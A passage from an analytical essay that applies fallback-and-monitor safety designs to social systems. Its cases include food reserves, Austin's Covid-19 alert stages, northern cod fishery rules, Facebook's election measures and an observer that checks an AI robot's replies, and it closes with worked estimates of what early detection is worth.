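The most promising idea for social systems is Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion that the backup should assume less about the world than the main system does. Engineers then don't need to identify the new model, as long as the backup's own assumptions are still true.

Suppose the main system's proof uses ten assumptions, and the fallback's proof uses three of them. If the alarm shows that exactly one of the ten has failed, and each is equally likely to be the one, the fallback has a 70 per cent chance of being unaffected. If three have failed, the chance falls to about 29 per cent. The car's fallback relies on the assumption about friction, which is the one that fails on the icy road.

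Assumptions about people often fail together. A public that stops trusting official forecasts may also stop trusting official prices and appeals. Suppose a city has 20 per cent less food than usual, and its fallback is to raise prices enough to cut demand by 20 per cent. If demand falls by half a per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, a 40 per cent rise is enough. If people respond half as strongly, the same rise cuts demand by only 10 per cent, and if they expect further rises, they may buy more now. The effect of an appeal to eat less also depends on how many people believe it. Neither measure is a good fallback when an alarm has shown that people no longer respond as predicted.

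A store of food relies more on arithmetic than on psychology:

stock tomorrow = stock today − food taken out + food delivered.

The equation holds whatever people believe. To use it, the city needs only an upper limit on what people take and a lower limit on what suppliers deliver.

### Food stocks, cash payments and spare beds

Suppose a city of a million people needs 400 tonnes of staple food a day and keeps 12,000 tonnes in reserve. If new supplies take 20 days to arrive, the reserve is sufficient as long as people take no more than 600 tonnes a day, one and a half times the usual amount. The city has to assume that people won't hoard more than this allows, but it doesn't have to predict whether they trust the government or what they would pay. Rationing would limit hoarding only if people accept the ration and don't collect it twice. Warehouse staff and drivers must also come to work.

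A reserve also runs out eventually, and by then deliveries must have resumed or people must be able to buy food in the usual way.

A city may know how much stock it has but not how well that stock will serve people. *Pharmacy stock and post-earthquake access to medicines in Tokyo* (2026) models a city after an earthquake, and its conclusions depend on how it links stock to service. If pharmacies can work at full capacity until their stock falls to a quarter of its initial level, average access rises from 0.608 to 0.664 late in the week. If service declines in proportion to stock, average access falls instead. Even under the first assumption, access in the worst tenth of simulations falls from 0.512 to 0.353, because some pharmacies run out under either rule. A city that checked only the average could therefore miss the neighbourhoods where the fallback fails.

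Cash payments let people decide what they need, so the city doesn't have to predict how they will spend the money. Paying $200 to each of 10,000 claimants costs $2 million. If the offer attracts 5,000 more applicants, the total rises to $3 million. The city could avoid predicting the number of applicants by paying all million residents automatically, but that would cost $200 million. The extra money would serve as a safety margin, as extra distance does for the car.

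Cash also depends on sellers. If shops raise prices by a quarter, $200 buys only what $160 bought before. If there isn't enough food, the payments affect who gets it but don't add to the supply. Cash is therefore a good fallback when people have lost income, as when the claims office stops deciding claims, but a poor one when goods have run out. It also works only if people can receive it and shops stay open.

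Modelling hospital beds requires the fewest assumptions about what patients believe, since someone with a broken hip needs a bed whatever they think of the government. Suppose a city has 1,000 beds and admits 170 patients a day for an average of five days, so 850 beds are in use. It could admit up to 200 patients a day, about 18 per cent more. That may be enough for accidents. In an epidemic, however, admissions depend on how people mix, and admissions that double every week would pass 200 a day in less than two days. The number of usable beds also depends on staff. If a tenth of the nurses stay at home and a tenth of the beds close as a result, only 50 spare beds remain.

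All three fallbacks have to be ready before the alarm, just as the drone has to slow down before it crosses the road. The monitor must therefore track reserves, such as the claims agency's trained staff. Managers may run these reserves down for good reasons. After a few quiet years, a hospital director with 150 empty beds and a waiting list for operations might fill 100 of them with planned patients. The city could then cope with only ten extra emergency admissions a day.

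## The closest working cases

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Austin, Texas, had a rule for when to protect its reserve of hospital beds, and it worked much like a Simplex switch. Fisheries managers, a social media company and designers of conversational AI have built similar arrangements. Together with bank suspensions and trading halts, these are the closest anyone has come to running Simplex on a social system.

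| Case | Admissible states | Fallback | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in Austin | Intensive care within its capacity | Stricter stages of restrictions, up to a stay-at-home order | Daily hospital admissions, averaged over a week |
| Northern cod in Canada | Stock above the level where serious harm begins | A closed or very small fishery | Collapse of the stock in 1992; now the estimated stock |
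| Facebook around the 2020 US election | No published limit | A more cautious ranking of posts | The company's judgement of the risk |
| Conversations with supervised AI | Conversation within chosen social norms | A new reply, a prepared reply or silence | A second model's assessment of the proposed reply |

### Austin's alert stages

In May 2020 the Austin metropolitan area, which has about 2.2 million people, adopted four COVID-19 alert stages. In the mildest, blue, people avoid large gatherings. The strictest, red, means a stay-at-home order with no public activities, gatherings or travel. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, explain how they chose the thresholds between stages.

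The monitor counted daily Covid-19 admissions to Austin's hospitals. Confirmed cases were a poor signal because they depended on how many people got tested, and deaths came weeks too late. The limit to protect was the number of intensive-care beds, since hospitals would run out of those beds and the trained staff for them before they ran out of ordinary beds.

The researchers simulated the epidemic 300 times with random variation. They looked for the thresholds with the lowest social cost that kept intensive care within its capacity in at least 95 per cent of runs. They assumed that a day in each stage costs ten times as much as a day in the next milder one, so a day in red counts as much as 1,000 days in blue. With 331 beds, the best rule was to enter red when admissions passed 120 a day. They then tested several rules on 300 new simulations:

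| Rule | What puts the city in red | Chance that intensive care overflows | Median days in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | More than 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 |
| Optimised, two stages | More than 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 |
| French government's thresholds | Covid-19 patients in 60% of intensive-care beds | 38% | 39 |
| Harvard Global Health Institute's thresholds | More than 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 0% | 42 |

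The French rule tracks the number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care, which is the quantity that must stay within its limit, and it performs worst. It puts the city in red at 199 patients, when 132 beds are still free. That is often too late, because people infected before the switch keep falling ill after it. Switching late doesn't spare the city a long closure either. The comparison favours the optimised rules, because the researchers tuned and tested them on the same model, but it still shows that the choice of signal greatly affects how well a rule works.

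In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for Covid-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Under the four-stage rule in the table, demand peaked at 255 patients in the median simulation. That rule had a 97 per cent chance of success in September, but with only 200 beds it would have failed more often than not. The researchers recalculated and lowered the triggers for the two strictest stages. City leaders delayed the announcement until admissions began to rise, because they feared undermining public trust.

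Austin entered red on 23 December and left it on 9 February, 48 days later. The number of patients in intensive care peaked at just below 200 on 12 January. By late March 2021, the city's county had recorded 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole.

Yang, Sürer and colleagues conclude that the switch to red prevented an overwhelming surge, "but just barely". They designed the system, and their team included people who worked for the city. Nobody knows how high the peak would have been without the switch, since many residents might have stayed at home anyway once they heard that hospitals were filling up. The lower death rate may also reflect other differences between Austin and the rest of Texas. Still, the city set a limit, published a signal, switched before reaching the limit and stayed within it.

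### A proven limit on infections

Control theorists have gone further and proved a guarantee for an epidemic, although only in a model. Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, start from the standard description of an epidemic, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. If S people are susceptible and I infected in a population of N, the number of infected people changes at the rate

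İ = β₀(1 − u)SI/N − γI.

Here β₀ is the rate of transmission without restrictions, γ is the rate of recovery, and u is the share of transmission that restrictions prevent. To keep I below a limit I_max, the controller chooses the mildest restrictions for which

İ ≤ α(I_max − I).

Infections may grow quickly while far below the limit, but their growth must slow as they approach it. The constant α determines how early the restrictions begin.

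The researchers fitted the model to American data from March to August 2020 and found β₀ = 0.33 and γ = 0.2 per day. They chose a limit of 200,000 infected people and α = 0.02. With these values, while nearly everyone is susceptible, restrictions begin at about 27,000 infected people, prevent a third of transmission at 100,000, and prevent 39 per cent at the limit, where infections stop growing. This controller tightens gradually, whereas Simplex switches between two controllers, but its guarantee has the same form, that a system starting within the limit stays within it.

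The fitted model even has a shelter, because infections fall without any restrictions once fewer than about 61 per cent of people are still susceptible. If the number of infected people stayed at the limit, 40,000 people a day would catch the virus, and the model's population of 33 million would take most of a year to reach that point. The fallback could then end, provided that immunity lasted.

A limit on total deaths is harder to keep because the total can never fall. In another simulation, Molnár and colleagues set the limit at 400,000. Their guarantee then requires that daily deaths at the start are at most 1.8 per cent of the deaths the limit still allows. If 100,000 people have already died, the limit allows another 300,000 deaths, so the controller has to take over while at most 5,400 people are dying each day. At 6,000 a day the state would still be admissible, but the guarantee would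 not apply.

Measurement delay is the main practical problem. Infected people take days to develop symptoms and more days to get a test. The researchers estimated the total delay at 11 days. They also estimated that the number of infected Americans rose from a few thousand to more than 100,000 over 11 days in March 2020. Their controller therefore uses the model to calculate what has probably happened since the latest data, and acts on the result.

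If that prediction is wrong by a bounded amount, the proof still holds, but for a higher limit. With the constants above, if the error makes the restrictions prevent two percentage points less transmission than they should, the guaranteed limit rises from 200,000 infected people to about 300,000. The published simulations avoid this problem by assuming that the controller has exact values for the delay and every other constant. *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics* (2026) continues this research for epidemics that spread through networks.

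### Compliance and the cost of closures

An epidemic is the strongest case for a social recoverable set because biology determines much of its course. Patients need a bed whatever they believe, and the virus itself doesn't respond to the city's dashboard. Austin could measure the state within days and express the limit as a single number. But the fallback works only by changing people's behaviour, and it was barely strong enough.

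Yang, Sürer and colleagues used hospital data to estimate how many others each infected person would infect in each stage if nobody were immune. The figure is 2.29 in blue and 1.02 in red, so even red, the stay-at-home order, would only have held the epidemic roughly level. Red prevented 78.2 per cent of transmission, just short of the 78.6 per cent needed to stop growth. If a tenth of the population is immune, the figure in red falls to 0.92 and infections slowly decline. But if tired residents complied a little less and red prevented only 70 per cent of transmission, the figure would be 1.26 even with that immunity, and infections would grow with the fallback in force.

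The researchers acknowledge that the system may fail to protect hospitals if people behave less carefully than it assumes. An earlier version of their study, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, says that nobody can predict when or how much public fatigue will raise transmission. It found its rules fairly robust to such increases, but not to weaker protection of the most vulnerable people. Austin responded to this uncertainty by checking the assumptions every week. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* describes the city's forecasting model, which combined hospital records with mobile phone locations to estimate current transmission and predict the need for beds three weeks ahead.

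The published thresholds could also change behaviour. As admissions approached the red threshold, residents might have become more careful, which would have helped, or might have held parties before the red restrictions banned them. The fifth condition, that the dynamics do not depend on the switching rule, was therefore only partly met, because the rule could affect how people behaved even though it did not affect the virus.

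Austin's admissible set covered only hospital beds, but closures also do harm. The researchers tried to keep this harm low but set no limit on it. If residents had refused to accept more than 30 days in red, the actual 48 days would have exceeded what they would accept, even though the hospitals coped. A closure that people will tolerate only for weeks is a fallback only if something else, such as a vaccine, arrives in that time.

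The system was possible because people agreed on what to avoid. American politicians fought over Covid-19 restrictions in 2020, but pictures from hospitals in Italy and New York had convinced nearly everyone that local authorities should prevent the same thing at home. The researchers deliberately chose goals that the city, state and federal governments could all accept. Of the five conditions, Austin best met those on observation and an agreed limit. Its model stayed valid only because people kept correcting it, and its fallback worked for as long as the city needed it.

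### Harvest control rules

Fisheries managers use similar thresholds over much longer periods. A harvest control rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that sets the permitted catch from an estimate of the stock. In a common version, boats may take a fixed share of the stock, h, when it is above a trigger level. Below that level the share shrinks, and it reaches zero at a lower level called the limit. For a stock B between the two levels, the permitted share is

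h × (B − B_limit)/(B_trigger − B_limit).

Suppose the limit is 300,000 tonnes, the trigger 600,000 tonnes and h 20 per cent. With a stock of 450,000 tonnes, boats may take 10 per cent, or 45,000 tonnes. If the stock falls to 330,000 tonnes, they may take only 2 per cent, or 6,600 tonnes. A 27 per cent fall in the stock therefore cuts the allowed catch by 85 per cent. Because the rule tightens gradually, boats have less reason to race for fish than they would ahead of a sudden closure.

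Canada sorts fish stocks into three zones. A stock below the limit is in the "critical zone", where scientists recommend leaving it alone as far as possible, according to ABC News' *Canada ends cod moratorium in Newfoundland after more than 30 years*. A stock above the limit is in the "cautious zone", where managers should still give priority to regrowth, until it reaches the "healthy zone".

### Northern cod

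Canada adopted these zones only after the northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador had collapsed. In the late 1980s, the catch limit was about 240,000 tonnes a year, according to The Narwhal. By February 1992 it was down to 120,000 tonnes, and that July the government closed the commercial fishery, expecting the moratorium to last two years.

The moratorium lasted almost 32 years. Oceans North's *Northern cod decision repeats mistakes of the past* (2024) calls the resulting job losses, usually put at about 30,000, one of the biggest in Canadian history. Fishing never stopped completely. Oceana Canada (2024), a conservation group, says the catch limit at the reopening was 38 per cent above that of the previous year's small "stewardship fishery", so the earlier limit must have been about 13,000 tonnes. The group put the stock at about 18 per cent of its size before the collapse and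 said it had hardly grown for nearly a decade.

The government could order boats back to port within days, but that order did not bring the cod back. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, were at 9 per cent of their earlier level in 2024, according to Oceans North, and a closure cannot replace that food. The closure may well have saved the stock from something worse, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But the officials who expected a recovery in two years greatly overestimated how quickly their fallback would work.

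The end of the moratorium depended on a new model. Memorial University Libraries' *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery* records that in January 2019 government scientists reported the stock was still far below its limit. In October 2023 a scientific review agreed on an improved model, according to evidence given to the House of Commons of Canada. The new model used more information on capelin and young cod, and data going back to 1954. It lowered the boundary of the critical zone. The Conversation's *The federal government has lifted the moratorium on northern cod fishing* reports that, under the new model, the cod had been in the cautious zone since 2016, three years before the 2019 report.

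Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) was the first to use the new model and limit. In June 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) ended the moratorium and set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, most of it for small inshore boats. Seafood processors welcomed the decision, but the union of inshore harvesters, whose members would do most of the fishing, asked the government to reverse it.

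Critics object that the limit changed rather than the stock. In The Independent's *DFO ‘rolling the dice’ with cod fishery announcement, says scientist*, George Rose calls the revision "just a change in the goalposts by which the stock is judged". He is right that the stock had barely grown, but that alone doesn't make the new limit wrong. A monitor that can correct its limit is better than one that never can. A limit based on more data may be better, and outside experts had reviewed the assessment.

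The stronger criticism concerns the margin for handing control back, which Simplex designs keep wide. A witness told the House of Commons of Canada that the stock was 24 per cent above its limit in 2024. According to Oceana Canada, the government's models predicted that the stock would probably fall below the limit within a few years under the new catch. On those figures, the reopening would fail the Simplex test for handing control back.

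Later estimates look better. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy*, the government's lead scientist for the stock puts it at about 524,000 tonnes in January 2025, twice the limit, with a 99 per cent probability that it is out of the critical zone. The reopened fishery's 18,000 tonnes would be about 3.4 per cent of that. But he also describes the stock as stable since 2017, with yearly estimates between 300,000 and 600,000 tonnes. If the limit is about 262,000 tonnes, as his figures imply, those estimates range from 15 per cent above the limit to more than double it. One season of fishing is not enough to show which side was right about the reopening.

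Of the five conditions, the fifth held best, because cod don't change their behavior in response to announcements. The fallback was available at once and people sustained it for a generation, despite great hardship in the communities that lived from fishing. The model and the observations were too uncertain to show clearly when the fallback had achieved its purpose, and agreement on the limit broke down when changing it would let boats go back to sea.

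### Facebook's "break glass" measures

Social media companies can change their systems much faster than a government can rebuild a fish stock. Around the US election of November 2020, Facebook used emergency measures that its staff called "break glass" measures. These included ranking posts so that users saw less material likely to be false or inflammatory. Facebook relaxed some of the measures after the election and restored some on 6 January 2021, when a crowd attacked the US Capitol.

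In Simplex terms, the ordinary ranking algorithm was the advanced controller and the cautious ranking was the fallback. The company could switch within hours. But it had published no limit on falsehood or incitement, so outsiders could not tell whether it had switched too early or too late, or switched back too soon. It was also judging the risk of unrest, which is much harder to measure than hospital admissions.

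Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence from that period. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a feed with the newest posts first for three months around the election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the algorithm, and their political attitudes did not change significantly. Many readers concluded that the algorithm had been protecting users from misinformation.

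Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the emergency measures were in force during part of the experiment and had reduced misinformation in the comparison group. If so, the experiment partly compared the newest-first feed with the fallback, which makes it weaker evidence about Facebook's normal algorithm. The drop in misinformation could have other causes, since news changes quickly after an election, but the criticism of the comparison would still hold.

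Even if the measures reduced what people saw, they may not have reduced unrest, which was their purpose. Facebook had a fast fallback and good data on its own posts, but it lacked an agreed limit and a tested model of how posts lead to violence. It also could not rerun the election without the measures.

### Conversations under supervision

The arrangement most like the proposals for AI applies to a conversation, which is much smaller than an election. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) treats a conversation with an AI system as a path through a set of states, some acceptable and some not. In its "Grounded Observer" design, a language model proposes each reply and an observer checks it before the user hears it. Ideally, the observer would let a reply through only if the conversation would remain acceptable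 however the user responded. Sha's simple controller for aircraft relies on a similar check.

Nobody can calculate this for a real conversation, so the observer uses scores. Suppose a user sounds frustrated, and the rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50 with a tolerance of 0.05. A reply that scores 0.47 passes, perhaps with a note to the language model to improve its next reply. A reply that scores 0.21 fails, and the language model has to write another. If its replies keep failing, the system can send a prepared one. For more important rules, designers can reduce the tolerance almost to zero.

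The first use was in small talk. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024) describes 150 casual conversations between three volunteers and three language models instructed to be friendly companions. On a five-point scale of wordiness, the models averaged 4.55 and the people 1.23. With each reply, the models gained about a tenth of a point in wordiness and lost as much in coherence. Each reply might be harmless, but after ten of them the models were lecturing. The researchers report that the observer prevented this drift where instructions alone had not. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

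The researchers next put a robot in the homes of autistic adults who wanted to practise small talk. In *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (2025), they report that participants enjoyed the week-long training and made progress in starting conversations and in eye contact. The robot skipped a session if a camera and a microphone detected that other people were present and talking. Ramnauth and colleagues write that the most important safety behaviour was often to do nothing. Inaction worked because the user, unlike claimants whose payments depend on the benefits agency's AI system, lost only a practice session that could take place later.

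In the riskiest deployment, a robot worked for a month in an American primary school, in a room for children too upset to stay in class. It could chat, guide breathing exercises, or draw and tell stories with the child. One observer supervised each activity, and another decided when to change activity, stop or stay silent. The researchers found that the range of acceptable behaviour could shrink abruptly. An open question that pleases a calm child may further upset one in distress, and even a good reply can seem dismissive if it comes late. Sometimes the robot had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, which would normally be rude.

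Ramnauth and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for any of these systems. The observer can enforce a rule only if it detects what the rule is about, and it may misread a user's feelings, intentions or surroundings without anyone noticing. The rules may also be incomplete, because social norms are hard to turn into scores. The researchers say their deployments show that the design can run with real users, but don't prove that it works better than other methods.

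Observation is therefore the weakest of the five conditions here, and the model of the user is rough. The limits are easier to agree on, because people readily recognise a lecture even if they find it hard to define good small talk. The fallback works well in the short term, because a robot can stop talking at once and a member of staff can take over. A child might learn that refusing to answer makes the robot stop, but that would do little harm.

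### What the working cases have in common

Austin's hospitals and the robots come closest to what Simplex requires. In both cases, somebody could measure an approaching problem in time to act, although the robots' measurements are much less reliable. Facebook had plenty of data but no stated limit to compare them with, and estimates of the cod stock varied too widely to give a clear answer.

The lever must also be fast compared with the danger. If a quantity doubles every d days, and it takes L days to notice the problem and bring it under control, the switch has to come when the quantity is at

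2^(−L/d)

of its limit. With infections that double every week and the 11-day delay that Molnár and colleagues estimated, that is about a third of the limit. If restrictions take another ten days to work, it is an eighth. A slow lever forces the city to act while the problem still looks small, when it is hardest to persuade people to accept a closure. Announced bank suspensions avoid this difficulty because the bank can stop paying at once.

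A fast intervention is not enough if it acts on the wrong thing. Canada could stop the fishing boats immediately, but the cod also needed food and time. Austin's restrictions acted directly on transmission and were still barely strong enough, whereas a robot that stops talking removes all of its own contribution to a bad conversation.

A fallback can be somewhat weaker if it only has to work for a short time. Austin had to hold out for weeks at a time until vaccination and immunity reduced the danger, and a teacher can take over from a robot within minutes. But the cod moratorium outlasted the working lives of many of the people it put out of work. In that time, the model, the limit and public support can all change.

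People also agreed more readily on a disaster to avoid than on a goal to reach. Almost everyone wants to avoid full hospitals or a more distressed child, including people who disagree about lockdowns or schooling. The agreement on cod was also about avoiding disaster while the stock was plainly close to ruin, and it weakened as the stock rose close enough to the limit for fishing to be possible.

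Many decisions an AI system might make for a society have none of these features. Suppose a city let such a system assign children to schools. Any effect on segregation would take years to appear, and by then families would have moved and schools would have hired or dismissed teachers. Residents would disagree about how much segregation was too much, and restoring the old rules would not move families back to where they had lived.

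## What detection is worth without a recoverable set

Suppose the city that lets an AI system assign children to schools also has a good monitor, which shows that families are not responding as the model predicted. The city can't move them back to where they lived, but the alarm is still worth something if it leads the city to do something useful that it would not otherwise have done.

The value of detection is the expected loss that people avoid because an alarm changes what they do, less the cost of alarms and responses. For a single fault that the monitor detects at time d, it is

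V(d) = H₀ − H(d) − C,

where H₀ is the total harm without an alarm, H(d) is the total harm with an alarm at time d, and C is the cost of the alarm and the response. If everyone carries on as before, H(d) equals H₀ and even a perfectly accurate alarm has no value.

### A sharp deadline and a slow loss

When a system has a recoverable set, detection is equally valuable at any time before the system leaves the set, and much less valuable afterwards. A warning to an F-16 heading for the ground saves the aircraft and its pilot if it comes while the fallback, rolling level and pulling up, can still prevent a crash. A warning five seconds earlier is no more valuable. If the warning comes a second too late, the fallback can't save the aircraft, and the warning helps only if the pilot has time to eject.

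Without a recoverable set, no response can keep the system within its limits, but a response can still reduce the harm. Suppose a faulty school assignment does $5 million of harm a month for 20 months, until the children it affects leave the school. Extra buses and tutors would prevent 60 per cent of the remaining harm and cost $15 million. After d months, the remaining harm is 100 − 5d, in millions of dollars, so detection is worth

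V(d) = 0.6 × (100 − 5d) − 15 = 45 − 3d.

| Months before detection | Remaining harm ($ million) | Harm the response prevents | Value after paying for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| 5 | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| 15 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 18 | 10 | 6 | −9, so the city should not respond |

Each month of delay costs $3 million until month 15, when the response is no longer worth its cost. Before then, a monitor that is one month faster saves $3 million regardless of when the delay occurs. For the F-16, an extra second of warning matters only if it determines whether the aircraft can recover.

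The value falls in a straight line because the harm is the same every month. If the total is still $100 million but the harm grows steadily, only about $26 million of it occurs in the first ten months, and detection at that point is worth about $29 million instead of $15 million. If the harm starts high and declines steadily, about $74 million of it occurs by then, and detection is worth less than $1 million. Late detection is therefore more useful for problems that build up, such as segregation, than for a sudden shock.

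The city also has to pay for the monitor when nothing is wrong. Suppose the assignment has a 20 per cent chance of being faulty, and the monitor detects 90 per cent of faults. When there is no fault, it has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, which leads to a needless $15 million response. Running it costs $1 million. Its expected value, in millions of dollars, is then

0.2 × 0.9 × (45 − 3d) − 0.8 × 0.1 × 15 − 1 = 5.9 − 0.54d.

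This reaches zero just before month 11. The city would respond to a known fault as late as month 15, but it should not buy a monitor that takes a year to detect a fault.

### Early warnings from a lake

Ecologists call a large, abrupt and lasting change in an ecosystem a regime shift. Before some shifts, measurements of the ecosystem fluctuate more, and each measurement correlates more strongly with the one before it. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) used a model of a lake fishery to test whether these signs appear early enough to act on.

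The lake contains predatory fish and smaller prey fish, which also eat the predators' young. Either type can dominate. Anglers can tip the lake towards the prey fish by catching too many predators. People who build houses on the shore can do the same by removing trees, because young predators hide among trees that have fallen into the shallow water.

The time available to act depended on what was causing the shift. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), reducing fishing could still prevent a permanent change ten years after a shift had begun. If shoreline building was the cause, restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift. Carpenter explains in Devitt's *Study* (2009), a university news release, that the trees take too long to grow.

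Large increases in the warning signs appeared only once a shift had begun. At that point, managers who can cut fishing still have about ten years to do so and could save the lake. Managers who have to restore the shore needed to start 45 years earlier, so the warning comes too late to help them.

A somewhat better alarm would not change this. Scientific American's *Ecosystems on the Brink* describes how Carpenter's team saw a change coming at Peter Lake, a real lake, 15 months before its food web flipped. With 15 more months of warning, the managers in the model who had to restore the shore would still be almost 44 years late.

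Some real shifts come without warning. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* explains that this happens when pressure on the ecosystem increases rapidly, shocks are too large or observations are too imprecise, though it also lists several successes. The title of *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* is a further reason for caution about relying on such signals.

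Biggs and her colleagues suggest looking for critical indicator levels at which managers should act, instead of just detecting that an indicator has changed. Austin had such a level for hospital admissions. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) adds that waiting for evidence of harm before acting is unwise in such systems, because the damage often becomes visible only after it is too late to prevent it.

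The figures of 10 and 45 years come from one model of a lake and can't be used to estimate how long a society would have. But in social policy, too, the value of an alarm depends on how early it comes compared with how long the remedy takes. A city can stop a harmful payment within days. If it has to train teachers or regain parents' trust, an alarm that comes a few months earlier may make little difference.

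### Learning before an irreversible step

If the remedy is slow and the harm permanent, it's better to find the error before committing to the policy. Economists have a way to value the chance to do this. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that couldn't be restored to its natural state after development. If people will learn more about the consequences later, preserving the land for now has an additional value, because they can still use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and Henry developed a similar idea the same year.

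The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has no such value if a city already knows the outcome, can undo the commitment at no cost or would learn nothing by waiting.

Suppose an AI system will produce a gain of 10 if its verified social model is correct and an irrevocable loss of 30 if it is wrong, again in millions of dollars. The probability that the model is correct is 0.7. If the city deploys the system everywhere at once, the expected result is

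0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2.

A monitor that found the error after deployment would be worth nothing here, because the city could no longer avoid any of the loss.

Now suppose the city could learn whether the model is correct by waiting a year, but waiting would reduce the possible gain from 10 to 8. If p is the probability that the model is correct, waiting has an expected result of 8p, because the city would deploy the system only if it learned that the model was correct. Deploying at once has an expected result of 10p − 30(1 − p). A city that ignored the chance to learn would deploy whenever p was above 75 per cent, while one that took it into account would wait unless p was above about 94 per cent. Above that level, deploying at once has the higher expected result, so option value does not rule out every irreversible step.

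Waiting may teach a city very little about how its residents will respond to a policy that does not exist yet. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), the economists Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann point out that Fisher's paper with Arrow assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, which they call independent learning. If a city can learn only by using its AI system, a pilot may be better than waiting.

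Suppose a pilot gains 3 if the model is correct and loses 3 if it is wrong. Expanding it brings the total to a gain of 8 or a loss of 30.

| Plan | Result if the model is correct (70%) | Result if it is wrong (30%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy fully at once | 10 | −30 | −2 |
| Run only the pilot | 3 | −3 | 1.2 |
| Run the pilot and expand it regardless | 8 | −30 | −3.4 |
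| Run the pilot and expand it only if the model is correct | 8 | −3 | 4.7 |

If the pilot reveals nothing about the model, the city should leave it at its original size, for an expected result of 1.2. If the pilot reveals whether the model is correct before the city decides, the expected result rises to 4.7. Detection is therefore worth 3.5, all of it from being able to expand a system that works. A city that would otherwise have expanded the pilot regardless gains 8.1, as long as it heeds the alarm.

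Pilots rarely settle the question so clearly. Suppose the pilot never condemns a correct model but detects a wrong one only with probability s. If the city expands whenever it hears no alarm, its expected result is

8.1s − 3.4.

With s = 0.8, this is about 3.1. If s is below about 0.57, the city would do better not to expand. A poor alarm can therefore do harm by making people too confident. A city that trusts a pilot with s = 0.5 can expect only 0.65, which is worse than the 1.2 it could have had by ignoring the alarm and keeping the pilot small.

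Hanemann later showed, in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), that option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. He also found that some results change when a developer can choose any scale instead of all or nothing, as is the case with the size of a pilot. A larger pilot may detect more errors, but it does more harm if the model is wrong. In this example, if a larger pilot would lose 6 instead of 3, it would have to raise the detection rate from 80 to more than 90 per cent to be worth the extra risk.

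### Other uses of a late alarm

An alarm that comes too late for the people already affected can still protect others. If the city discovers only in month 18 that the school assignments are faulty, its own response is no longer worthwhile. But suppose nine other cities introduced the same system a year later. They are in month 6, when detection is worth $27 million to each, or $243 million in total.

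This requires the first city to publish a failure that its officials may prefer to hide. The other cities also need to know whether their residents resemble those in the first city. If the residents differ, the warning might lead these cities to abandon a system that works for them. The warning is still a good reason to postpone any expansion while they check.

An alarm can also help people claim compensation. Suppose an irrevocable loss of $30 million falls on 3,000 families, an average of $10,000 each. Compensation moves the cost to the operator or to the residents who benefited from the system, and it can let families pay for a tutor or another move, though it does not undo the harm. But an operator that has to pay only for faults its own monitor finds has a reason not to look hard for them. An independent monitor would avoid this problem.

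Attribution, meaning evidence of what caused the harm, helps with future decisions. If segregation rises after the new assignments begin, the cause could be the AI system, rising rents or a factory closure. If the city gets the cause wrong, it may replace a system that didn't cause the rise with something worse, or reuse one that did.

### When a public alarm does harm

Even a correct alarm can make things worse. A public warning that a bank's depositors are becoming nervous could start a run. This danger exists wherever people benefit from acting before everyone else does.

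Suppose the city has 12,000 tonnes of food in reserve, new supplies are 20 days away, and residents have begun to hoard a little, taking 500 tonnes a day. The reserve would last 24 days, which is long enough. The monitor correctly detects the hoarding, the city announces it, and alarmed residents start taking 700 tonnes a day. The reserve now lasts only about 17 days. Detection has negative value here because the announcement makes the city run out of food about three days before new supplies arrive.

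The city could alert only its food suppliers, but then households with special diets could not prepare, other cities would not receive a warning, and a leak might cause more panic than an announcement. A better option is to announce the alarm and the response together. If the city has a ration ready that limits total use to 600 tonnes a day, and people accept it, the reserve will last the full 20 days. Whether a public alarm helps or hurts can depend on what the city prepared beforehand.

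### Collingridge's correctable decisions

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his argument that a technology is easiest to control early on, when people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

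*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not foresee problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Now the problems are obvious, but the car is hard to change because so many other technologies depend on it.

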